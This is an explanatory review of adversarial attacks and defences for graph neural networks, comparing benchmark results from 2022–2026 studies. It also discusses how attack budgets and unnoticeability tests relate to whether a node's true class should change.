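A better attack could lower any of these results further, including the GCN's. But researchers had been refining attacks on the GCN for years, so its measured robustness is probably closer to its true robustness. If so, the comparison still makes the defences look more robust relative to the GCN than they are.

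Models with higher accuracy on the clean graph also tended to be more robust, so the defences didn't have to trade accuracy for robustness. The main tests used only small graphs. In a separate test on the larger ogbn-arxiv graph, using a single random seed, Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked a version of Jaccard-GCN that compares numerical features by cosine similarity. It resisted an attack designed for a plain GCN, but under an adaptive attack it did slightly worse than no defence.

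### A set of altered graphs for testing new defences

Designing an attack for each new defence takes time, so Mujkanovic and colleagues published the altered graphs from their experiments. Researchers can test a new defence on these graphs. If even one graph removes the defence's advantage over a GCN, the defence isn't robust in the worst case, and researchers don't need to design an attack to show this.

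This works because some attacks transfer well between models. Graphs altered to fool Pro-GNN also did considerable damage to other models, and for poisoning, the attacks on Pro-GNN and RGCN together were nearly as strong a test as the best pair. But the strongest attack on a model was the one designed for it in 15 of the 16 comparisons, which covered eight models under evasion and poisoning.

Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust. SVD-GCN, the weakest of the seven defences, would have partly passed if the set had not included the graphs altered to attack it. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a defence should also make a serious attempt to break it. This is still not routine. For example, Cui and colleagues did not test GJDNet against an adaptive attack in 2026.

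### The 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues retested both the attacks and the defences, assuming an attacker who doesn't know which model or defence the operator uses. They ran seven attacks against four ordinary graph networks and nine defended ones. The attacks were Nettack, SGA, PR-BCD, GOttack, the projected gradient attack, FGA (which picks the edge with the strongest gradient) and a simple baseline of their own.

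The benchmark involved training 453,461 models, about 78% of them to choose settings. For each data split, the GCN had 2,187 combinations of settings, with two to four layers and different ways of combining neighbours, so the model under attack wasn't always the standard two-layer GCN. Ngo and colleagues kept the combination with the best validation accuracy on the clean graph, as an operator would, whereas Mujkanovic and colleagues had tuned for robustness against known attacks.

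Each run targeted 50 nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack: the ten with the most links, the ten with the fewest, the ten with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest, and ten chosen at random. On the small graphs, each result covers 750 attacks, from three runs on each of five splits. The table gives the percentage of Cora targets misclassified after a single edge change.

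| Attack | GCN, evasion | GNNGuard, evasion | GCN, poisoning | GNNGuard, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 13.2 | 6.3 | 15.5 | 6.9 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 6.7 | 30.0 | 7.5 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 6.8 | 33.5 | 7.5 |
| Projected gradient | 29.3 | 6.8 | 31.7 | 6.9 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 8.1 | 32.8 | 8.9 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 8.4 | 29.3 | 9.6 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 8.4 | 33.3 | 10.3 |

Adding or removing a single link made the GCN misclassify almost a third of the targets. The six published attacks performed similarly with one change, and because results typically varied by about four to seven points between runs, their order in the GCN columns means little. With two to five changes, Nettack was the strongest evasion attack in 36 of 48 tests on undefended models for Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. With five changes, it made the Cora GCN misclassify 63.7% of the targets.

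Nettack's average success rate with one change was 27.8% for evasion and 32.5% for poisoning. Poisoning is usually harder, but in both cases the attacker worked on a surrogate without knowing the model's weights, which removes much of evasion's usual advantage.

### How the defences compare

The next table shows the average success of all seven attacks against eight of the defences on the three citation graphs, with evasion and poisoning combined. ElasticGNN limits the influence of neighbours that differ strongly from a node. GARNET rebuilds the graph from its main patterns, then removes unimportant links.

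| Defence | Misclassified after one change (%) | After five changes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GNNGuard | 5.5 | 17.6 |
| RUNG | 18.8 | 33.2 |
| GARNET | 18.9 | 45.2 |
| GRAND | 20.3 | 40.9 |
| GCORN | 21.1 | 34.9 |
| ElasticGNN | 23.4 | 43.9 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 24.8 | 50.9 |
| RGCN | 28.8 | 55.6 |

The same average for the undefended GCN, calculated from the individual results, is 28.7% after one change. RGCN therefore gave no protection, even against attackers who knew nothing about it, and Jaccard-GCN gave very little. RUNG and GCORN took too long to test on PubMed, so their averages cover only Cora and Citeseer.

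These percentages also don't reflect each model's accuracy before the attack, because every target was a node that the model had classified correctly. A network that ignored all links would score a perfect 0%, however poor its predictions were. The area measure of Mujkanovic and colleagues avoids this by accounting for accuracy on the clean graph.

### A simple attack that often wins

The baseline, L¹D-RND, needs no surrogate model or gradients. For each change, it chooses at random whether to add or remove a link. To add one, it randomly samples nodes that aren't neighbours of the target and links the target to the one with the most links. To remove one, it samples the target's neighbours and disconnects the one with the largest sum of features over itself and its own neighbours. Attacking 50 Cora targets took 0.2 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for Nettack and 159 for PR-BCD.

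This attack was the weakest overall against undefended models on the citation graphs, which may be because a GCN gives little weight to a neighbour with many links. Against defended models, however, Ngo and colleagues report that it was the strongest attack in 19 of 45 evasion tests and 18 of 45 poisoning tests. Many of these wins probably come from one defence, GRAND, on which the attack ranked first in 26 of 30 tests. It always ranked last on Jaccard-GCN.

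Ngo and colleagues suggest that defences are designed for carefully optimised changes and are less prepared for crude ones. The 2022 attack on SVD-GCN also relied on links to hubs, which supports the idea that defences can be weak against changes that hardly affect a plain GCN. An attack optimised on an undefended GCN may be no better than a simple rule against a defended one.

### Heterophilous graphs change the ranking

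Squirrel and Chameleon are networks of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages mostly differ in class. The ranking of the attacks was very different on these graphs. The table gives the percentage of targets that an undefended GCN misclassified in the evasion tests.

| Attack | Squirrel, one change | Squirrel, five changes | Chameleon, one change | Chameleon, five changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
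| GOttack | 13.3 | 13.6 | 23.5 | 22.8 |
| Simple baseline | 24.9 | 71.5 | 21.9 | 66.5 |
| SGA | 52.0 | 66.8 | 45.5 | 55.3 |
| FGA | 62.4 | 71.6 | 62.4 | 61.1 |
| PR-BCD | 69.9 | 73.1 | 58.0 | 73.5 |

Across the undefended models, Nettack's average rank worsened from 1.6 on the citation graphs to 5.5 on these two, while FGA's improved from 3.1 to 1.9. Nettack's linear surrogate is probably not the reason, because SGA uses one too. On Squirrel, Nettack's success hardly rose as the budget grew, even though the simple baseline fooled 71.5% of the targets with five changes. This suggests that the Nettack code was barely working on that graph, perhaps for a technical reason, so the low figure may not measure the method fairly.

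It is also surprising that one link could do so much damage on Squirrel, where the average page has about 80 links. The tuning may explain this, because some of the permitted GCN settings take the largest value among the neighbours instead of an average, so a single extreme neighbour can determine the result.

Most attacks did much worse with a defence in place. RUNG limited every attack to less than 3% on both graphs when the attacker made one change after training, but to between 6% and 21% when the change came before training. GNNGuard prevented all misclassification of targets on Chameleon at every budget, but it did so by deleting every edge in the graph, which also removed all the information in the links.

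Ngo and colleagues interpret some of these numbers inconsistently. In the main text they treat RUNG's low rates as a success, but in the appendix they describe the drop from 18.6% on citation graphs to 1.5% on heterophilous ones as a decline in the defence. The figures match the misclassification rates elsewhere in the paper, so lower is better and the interpretation in the appendix seems to be wrong.

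### Few attacks finish on a larger graph

Ngo and colleagues allowed 120 hours for each set of attacks. On ogbn-arxiv, only SGA, PR-BCD and the simple baseline finished, and only against an undefended GCN and GraphSAGE. FGA and the projected gradient attack ran out of memory. Nettack took about 21 minutes to find one change for one target, while SGA took about half a second after training its surrogate.

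| Attack | GCN, one change (%) | GCN, five changes (%) | GraphSAGE, one change (%) | GraphSAGE, five changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 16.0 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 34.7 |
| PR-BCD | 23.3 | 39.3 | 20.7 | 28.0 |
| SGA | 36.7 | 58.7 | 40.7 | 71.3 |

SGA was clearly the strongest attack. PR-BCD had beaten it in Geisler and colleagues' tests on the same graph, where PR-BCD worked directly on the model under attack. Here it worked on a surrogate GCN, and it seems to be much weaker when the attacker has to guess the model. Against GraphSAGE, which differs more from the surrogate, PR-BCD did worse than the simple baseline with five changes. GraphSAGE had been the most robust undefended model on the citation graphs, but here SGA fooled it more often than it fooled the GCN.

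### Why GNNGuard looks strong in 2026

GNNGuard offered no clear protection in 2022 but was the best defence on the citation graphs in 2026. These results are compatible because the attackers knew different things. Most of the 2026 attacks were computed on undefended surrogate models, and such attacks tend to add links between dissimilar nodes. GNNGuard cuts those links. The 2022 attackers knew about this filter and chose false neighbours that were similar to the target.

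Ngo and colleagues state that attacks designed to evade a particular defence are outside the scope of their benchmark. They did test a version of PR-BCD that attacks the defended model directly, and it performed only marginally better or worse than the ordinary version. This is weak evidence of robustness, because a standard attack applied to a defended model can fail when its gradients are not useful. The 2022 attack on GNNGuard needed adjustments to overcome this problem.

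On graphs with high homophily, GNNGuard appears to help a good deal against attackers without full knowledge, who are a realistic threat. But its code is public and its rule is easy to guess, so an operator who expects a determined attacker should not rely on the 5.5% figure.

### Why high-degree nodes fell in 2018 but held in 2026

In 2018, Nettack fooled a GCN on nearly all targets, including those with more than 100 links. In 2026, the best-connected targets were misclassified only 5% to 28% of the time, even without a defence. For Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD on Cora, the average misclassification rate across the four undefended networks fell from 88% for papers with one link to 61% for those with five, 31% for those with ten and 18% for those with fifteen.

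The difference comes from the budget. Zügner and colleagues allowed two more changes than the target had links, while Ngo and colleagues never allowed more than five. The table shows the share of the target's neighbours that would be false if the attacker used the whole budget to add links.

| Target's genuine links | Five changes | Degree plus two |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 of 8 (63%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
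| 20 | 5 of 25 (20%) | 22 of 42 (52%) |
| 150 | 5 of 155 (3%) | 152 of 302 (50%) |

The 2022 experiments support this explanation. When the budget was a fixed percentage of the target's degree, Mujkanovic and colleagues fooled the same share of one-link targets as of five-link targets. They also found that global attacks, which can distribute the budget across the whole graph, caused nodes of all degrees to be misclassified about equally often, although many researchers had expected these attacks to concentrate on nodes with few links.

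If every false link costs the attacker money or risks discovery, a fixed limit on the number of changes is more realistic, and well-connected nodes are safer under it. A limit that grows with a node's degree is more useful for checking whether the model itself treats well-connected nodes differently.

The choice of targets also affects the averages. Ngo and colleagues argue that the usual method from 2018, which selects targets by margin and at random, includes too few high-degree nodes and so makes attacks look too strong. Adding targets chosen by degree lowered average attack success by 9.8 points, and by about 15 on PubMed. But the ten highest-degree nodes make up 20% of the benchmark's targets and less than 0.5% of Cora's test papers, so its averages don't describe a typical paper either. Results for each range of degrees are more informative than either average.

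Tuning the models changed the results less on average, by about 5 points in either direction, but changed some by as much as 19. Tuned models were generally less robust than models with fixed settings on Cora and Citeseer, while some were more robust on PubMed. A difference of a few points between two attacks or defences may therefore come from the models' settings rather than the methods.

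## 2022 and 2023: when a changed graph should change the answer

A slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so a model that now labels it a dog has made a mistake. Mistakes are harder to identify when a graph is altered. If a paper with two links to theory papers gains four links to neural networks papers, its neighbourhood suggests a different topic, and a new label may be reasonable. Yet experiments on GCNs normally count every such change of label as a successful attack. Dai and colleagues noticed this problem in 2018 and declined to treat the loss of two links as a fair attack. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues measured the extent of the problem in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023).

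### Graphs with a known best answer

Nobody knows exactly how many false links should change a real paper's class. Gosch and colleagues therefore generated artificial graphs with a contextual stochastic block model. The model assigns each node to one of two classes at random and draws its features from a normal distribution around its class mean. It links two nodes with probability p if they share a class and q if they don't. With 1,000 nodes, p = 0.63% and q = 0.15%, a node has on average about 3.2 links within its class and 0.7 to the other class, as in Cora.

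Anyone who knows these probabilities can work out the best possible classifier. It picks the more probable class, given the node's features, its links and the classes of the other nodes. The natural logarithm of the odds in favour of a class is

log-odds = evidence from features + (s − t) ln(p/q)

where s is the number of neighbours in that class and t the number in the other. Missing links carry some evidence too, but in a sparse graph one more or fewer hardly matters.

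Suppose links within a class are four times as likely as links across classes, so each neighbour shifts the log-odds by ln 4, or about 1.39. A node has two neighbours of its own class, and its features add 1.0, so the log-odds in favour of its own class are 3.77. An attacker then links it to nodes of the other class.

| False links added | Log-odds | Probability of the original class (%) |
|---|---|---|
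| 0 | 3.77 | 98 |
| 1 | 2.39 | 92 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 73 |
| 3 | −0.39 | 40 |
| 4 | −1.77 | 15 |

The node's label should stay the same after two false links are added, but change after three. The 2018 tests of Nettack used a budget of the node's degree plus 2, which allows four false links for this node, whose degree is 2.

Gosch and colleagues use the best classifier to define two kinds of failure, both of which require that the model and the best classifier agree on the original graph. An altered graph is an adversarial example if the model's prediction changes and the best classifier's doesn't. It is an over-robust example if the best classifier's prediction changes and the model's doesn't. In the table, a model that switches after one or two links has been fooled, while one that keeps the original class after three or four is over-robust. An ordinary robustness test with a budget of four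 would penalise a model for switching at the third link, even though the best classifier also switches there, and would give a perfect score to a model that never switches.

### How often common budgets change the class

The next table gives the percentage of nodes whose most probable class changed when the attacker spent the whole budget on links to the other class. K is the distance between the two class means, in standard deviations, so a higher K means more informative features. The last row gives the accuracy of the best classifier that ignores links.

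| Budget | K = 0.1 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change | 14.3 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Two changes | 35.9 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Three changes | 58.5 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| Degree | 75.7 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Degree plus 2 | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |
| Accuracy without links | 50.8 | 68.4 | 83.4 | 92.6 | 99.3 |

These figures describe the most damaging graphs within each budget, because no attack can change the best classifier's answer with fewer changes. Real attacks come close. At K = 1, with a budget of the node's degree plus 2, Nettack's changes altered the class of 90.1% of nodes. Nettack had the same budget in 2018, when it almost always succeeded on citation graphs, so some of those misclassifications may have been sensible responses to a new neighbourhood.

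Most failures under small budgets are probably real errors, though. At K = 1, a single change altered the true class of at most 9% of nodes. In the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, a single change made an undefended GCN misclassify about 30% of its Cora targets. The comparison is only rough because the graphs and targets differ.

### Models that ignore too much

Gosch and colleagues measure over-robustness as the share of a model's apparent robustness that lies beyond the point where the class should change. If a model keeps its prediction through all four false links in the example, but the correct class changes at the third, half of the model's robustness is over-robustness.

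The attack used to test the models is deliberately weak. It links the target to the nodes of the other class whose features are most like the target's. A GCN uses a neighbour's features but not its label, so it treats these neighbours much like members of the target's own class. The best classifier is given their labels and counts each one as evidence for the other class.

Label propagation can give a network some of this information. It combines the network's predictions with the known labels and spreads both along the links. The table shows over-robustness in per cent with and without this step, at K = 1 and with a budget equal to the target's degree.

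| Model | Weak attack | Nettack | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 25.7 → 19.3 | 6.0 → 2.0 | 81.2 → 87.6 |
| APPNP | 24.3 → 18.2 | 9.0 → 3.1 | 82.4 → 88.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 26.8 → 18.6 | 15.7 → 7.1 | 79.9 → 88.1 |
| Network without links | 30.7 → 15.2 | 28.4 → 10.2 | 64.6 → 89.3 |

All the graph networks were over-robust, and under the weak attack they were nearly as over-robust as a network that ignores links. Nettack revealed much less over-robustness in the GCN because it usually changed the GCN's prediction before the true class changed. The same model can therefore be too sensitive to some links and not sensitive enough to others.

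Label propagation reduced over-robustness in every case and also raised accuracy. The accuracy gain was large probably because an unusually high share of the existing nodes, at least 80%, had labels. Label propagation alone was 89.2% accurate on these graphs.

Over-robustness is harder to establish on real graphs because their best classifier is unknown. On Cora-ML, Gosch and colleagues linked papers to similar papers from a single wrong class. Half of the papers with only one genuine link kept their predicted class after more than ten of these links were added. Ten links to one field should normally outweigh one link to another, so this suggests over-robustness but doesn't prove it. Adding label propagation lowered the highest of these link counts and left accuracy about the same.

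Gosch and colleagues also prove that a model can be robust without losing accuracy when it classifies a new node in a labelled graph. Adversarial and over-robust examples are both defined by comparing a model with the best classifier, so the best classifier itself has neither. The proof doesn't show that a GCN can learn this classifier.

### Injected nodes that stand out

A year earlier, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, had asked whether changes to a graph look natural. They studied attackers who add fake nodes, and measured how well a node u fits its surroundings by

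h(u) = cos(xᵤ, Σ xⱼ/√(dⱼdᵤ))

where the sum runs over the neighbours j of u. This is a version of homophily that uses features instead of classes, since an attacker may not know the classes.

Chen and colleagues prove that, against an undefended linear GCN, adding nodes can do at least as much damage as adding links with the same budget. An attacker can replace each false link with a fake node that has the same effect, then adjust the node's features to do more harm. But each adjustment also makes the fake node less similar to its target, and their cosine similarity often becomes negative. A defence such as GNNGuard, which deletes links between very dissimilar nodes, then removes the fake node's links and leaves most genuine ones.

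Suppose each node has two features, a and b, and a − b is its lead for the correct class. The target has features (1, 0) and a lead of 1. A fake neighbour at (−1, 1) has a lead of −2, so averaging the two nodes gives a lead of −0.5 and flips the prediction. But their cosine similarity is −0.71, so a filter that deletes links with negative similarity removes this one. A fake neighbour at (0.2, 1) has a similarity of 0.20 to the target and passes the filter. Its lead is only −0.8, so the attacker needs two of them to flip the prediction, which bring the average lead to −0.2.

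Chen and colleagues build this compromise into the attack. The attacker maximises

model's loss + λ × average h(u) over the fake nodes

where λ sets how much fitting in matters. The table compares TDGIA, the injection attack of Zou and colleagues, with and without the second term. It gives the accuracy in per cent of the best similarity filter, and of the best defence strengthened with measures such as layer normalisation and adversarial training. Computers is a network of products that customers bought together.

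| Graph | Filter, TDGIA | Filter, TDGIA with homophily | Strengthened, TDGIA | Strengthened, TDGIA with homophily | Network without links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.4 | 57.0 | 85.7 | 79.5 | 61.8 |
| Citeseer | 74.8 | 60.9 | 75.3 | 72.5 | 65.6 |
| Computers | 88.3 | 74.8 | 91.4 | 90.4 | 84.1 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 64.5 | 49.4 | 71.0 | 63.6 | 52.5 |

On all four graphs, the attack with the homophily term made even the best filter less accurate than a network that ignores the links. The strengthened defences stayed much more accurate. The term also slightly weakened the attack against undefended models, as in the two-feature example.

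The damage to homophily seems to come mainly from the invented features. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) tested an injection attack that added real users from other graphs with their features unchanged. Homophily hardly changed, and no altered test graph had a score below the range found in the training data.

### What tests of unnoticeability miss

Chen and colleagues measure whether a paper suits its neighbours, which Nettack's tests on degrees and word pairs do not check. The word test also starts from a paper's original words, and a fake paper has none.

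None of these tests ensures that a node keeps its class. An attacker could remove a link between two theory papers and another between two neural networks papers, then link each theory paper to a different one of those neural networks papers. Every paper would still have the same number of links, so the degree test would not detect the change. Repeating this swap could turn a homophilous graph into a heterophilous one. Gosch and colleagues also ran Nettack with and without its degree test on artificial graphs with a power-law degree distribution, and over-robustness hardly differed.

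Similarly, the homophily measure can miss a change in a node's most probable class. An attacker can link the node to members of the other class whose features resemble its own, as in the weak attack, and barely change its homophily.

These tests are also easy to evade. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, tried four of them on Cora, including Nettack's degree test and one based on Chen and colleagues' homophily measure. Their attacker generated four times as many false links as needed and kept the ones that disturbed the test least. This lowered the tests' scores by 64% to 100% and reduced attack performance by at most two percentage points. The scores stayed near zero until the attacker had added false links equal to 5% to 12% of the original edges. However, Jo and colleagues judged significance at the usual 5% level, and Nettack's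 cut-off is far stricter.

They propose training a model to recognise false links instead. On Cora attacked with Metattack, the model gave a genuine link a better score than a false one 89% of the time, compared with 84% for plain cosine similarity. On the heterophilous Squirrel graph, the figures were 97% and 45%. This is a better test of whether an operator could find the false links, but it doesn't determine whether the target's class should have changed.

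The same distinction applies to BadGraph, the 2026 attack on links and text. Chen, Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how much the attack can change the homophily of the whole graph, and call this a formal guarantee of stealth. The limit grows with the number of edits, so any attack that makes few edits would have a low limit. The limit doesn't cover the target's own neighbourhood, where a deleted link and a rewritten title may be conspicuous.

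### Should a security test care about the true class?

One reply is that an attacker's links are not genuine evidence of a node's class. A fraudulent seller doesn't become honest by acquiring links to honest customers, and a theory paper keeps its topic whoever cites it. Even in the artificial graphs, an attacked node keeps its original class. The attack changes only the best guess of that class, which is calculated as if every link were genuine. On this view, the operator wants the original answer however many false links the attacker adds.

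Mujkanovic and colleagues limit only the number of changed edges, because the strongest attack gives the tightest upper bound on a model's robustness. For defences, *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) similarly argues that a bound on the harm from the worst graph within a budget also covers every other graph within that budget.

This reply is weak because the operator sees only the final graph, and a model that ignores three false links will also ignore three genuine ones. In the worked example, an unattacked node with the same features and the same five links would belong to the original class only 40% of the time. But if more than 16% of the nodes with this pattern are attacked nodes that really belong to the original class, keeping the original label is the better guess. With four false links, the threshold is 42%. The right amount of robustness therefore depends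 on how common attacks are, which neither the budget nor the block model specifies.

### Choosing a budget

A test for errors in how a model uses a graph should keep the budget too small to change a node's true class, and this limit differs between nodes. The node in the worked example keeps its true class after two false links, but it would keep it after six if its features added 6.0 to the log-odds instead of 1.0. Nobody can calculate the limit for a real paper, so reporting results for every budget from one change upwards is safer than reporting them for a single large budget. On sparse graphs, failures after one or two changes are the most convincing, and results for budgets near the target's degree should be treated with caution.

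With a limit only on changes to the whole graph, an attacker can still replace all of a paper's neighbours, so each node needs its own limit too.

For a security test, the budget should reflect how many links an attacker can change and which ones. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) considers groups of fraudsters who share many neighbours. Adding up the fraudsters' degrees would count shared neighbours repeatedly and make the budget too large, so the attack uses a smaller budget and keeps the average degree of the fake nodes in proportion to the rest of the graph. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) limits changes both across the whole graph and at each node, and allows them only on a chosen set of "fragile" edges. In a citation network, this set could exclude the reference lists of published papers.

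Recent work often doesn't consider whether changing the graph also changes a node's true class. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* treats any changed prediction within the budget as a lack of robustness, and a 2026 survey, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, defines an attack as a search within a budget for the graph that most increases the model's loss. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* sets the budget to the target node's degree to keep changes unnoticeable, and describes this as common practice. In the artificial graphs at K = 1, that budget was enough to change the true class of 55% of nodes.

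Taking the true class into account affects models' measured robustness more than their ranking. When Gosch and colleagues used strong attacks, models ranked in the same order with or without this adjustment. With weak attacks, the order could change considerably.
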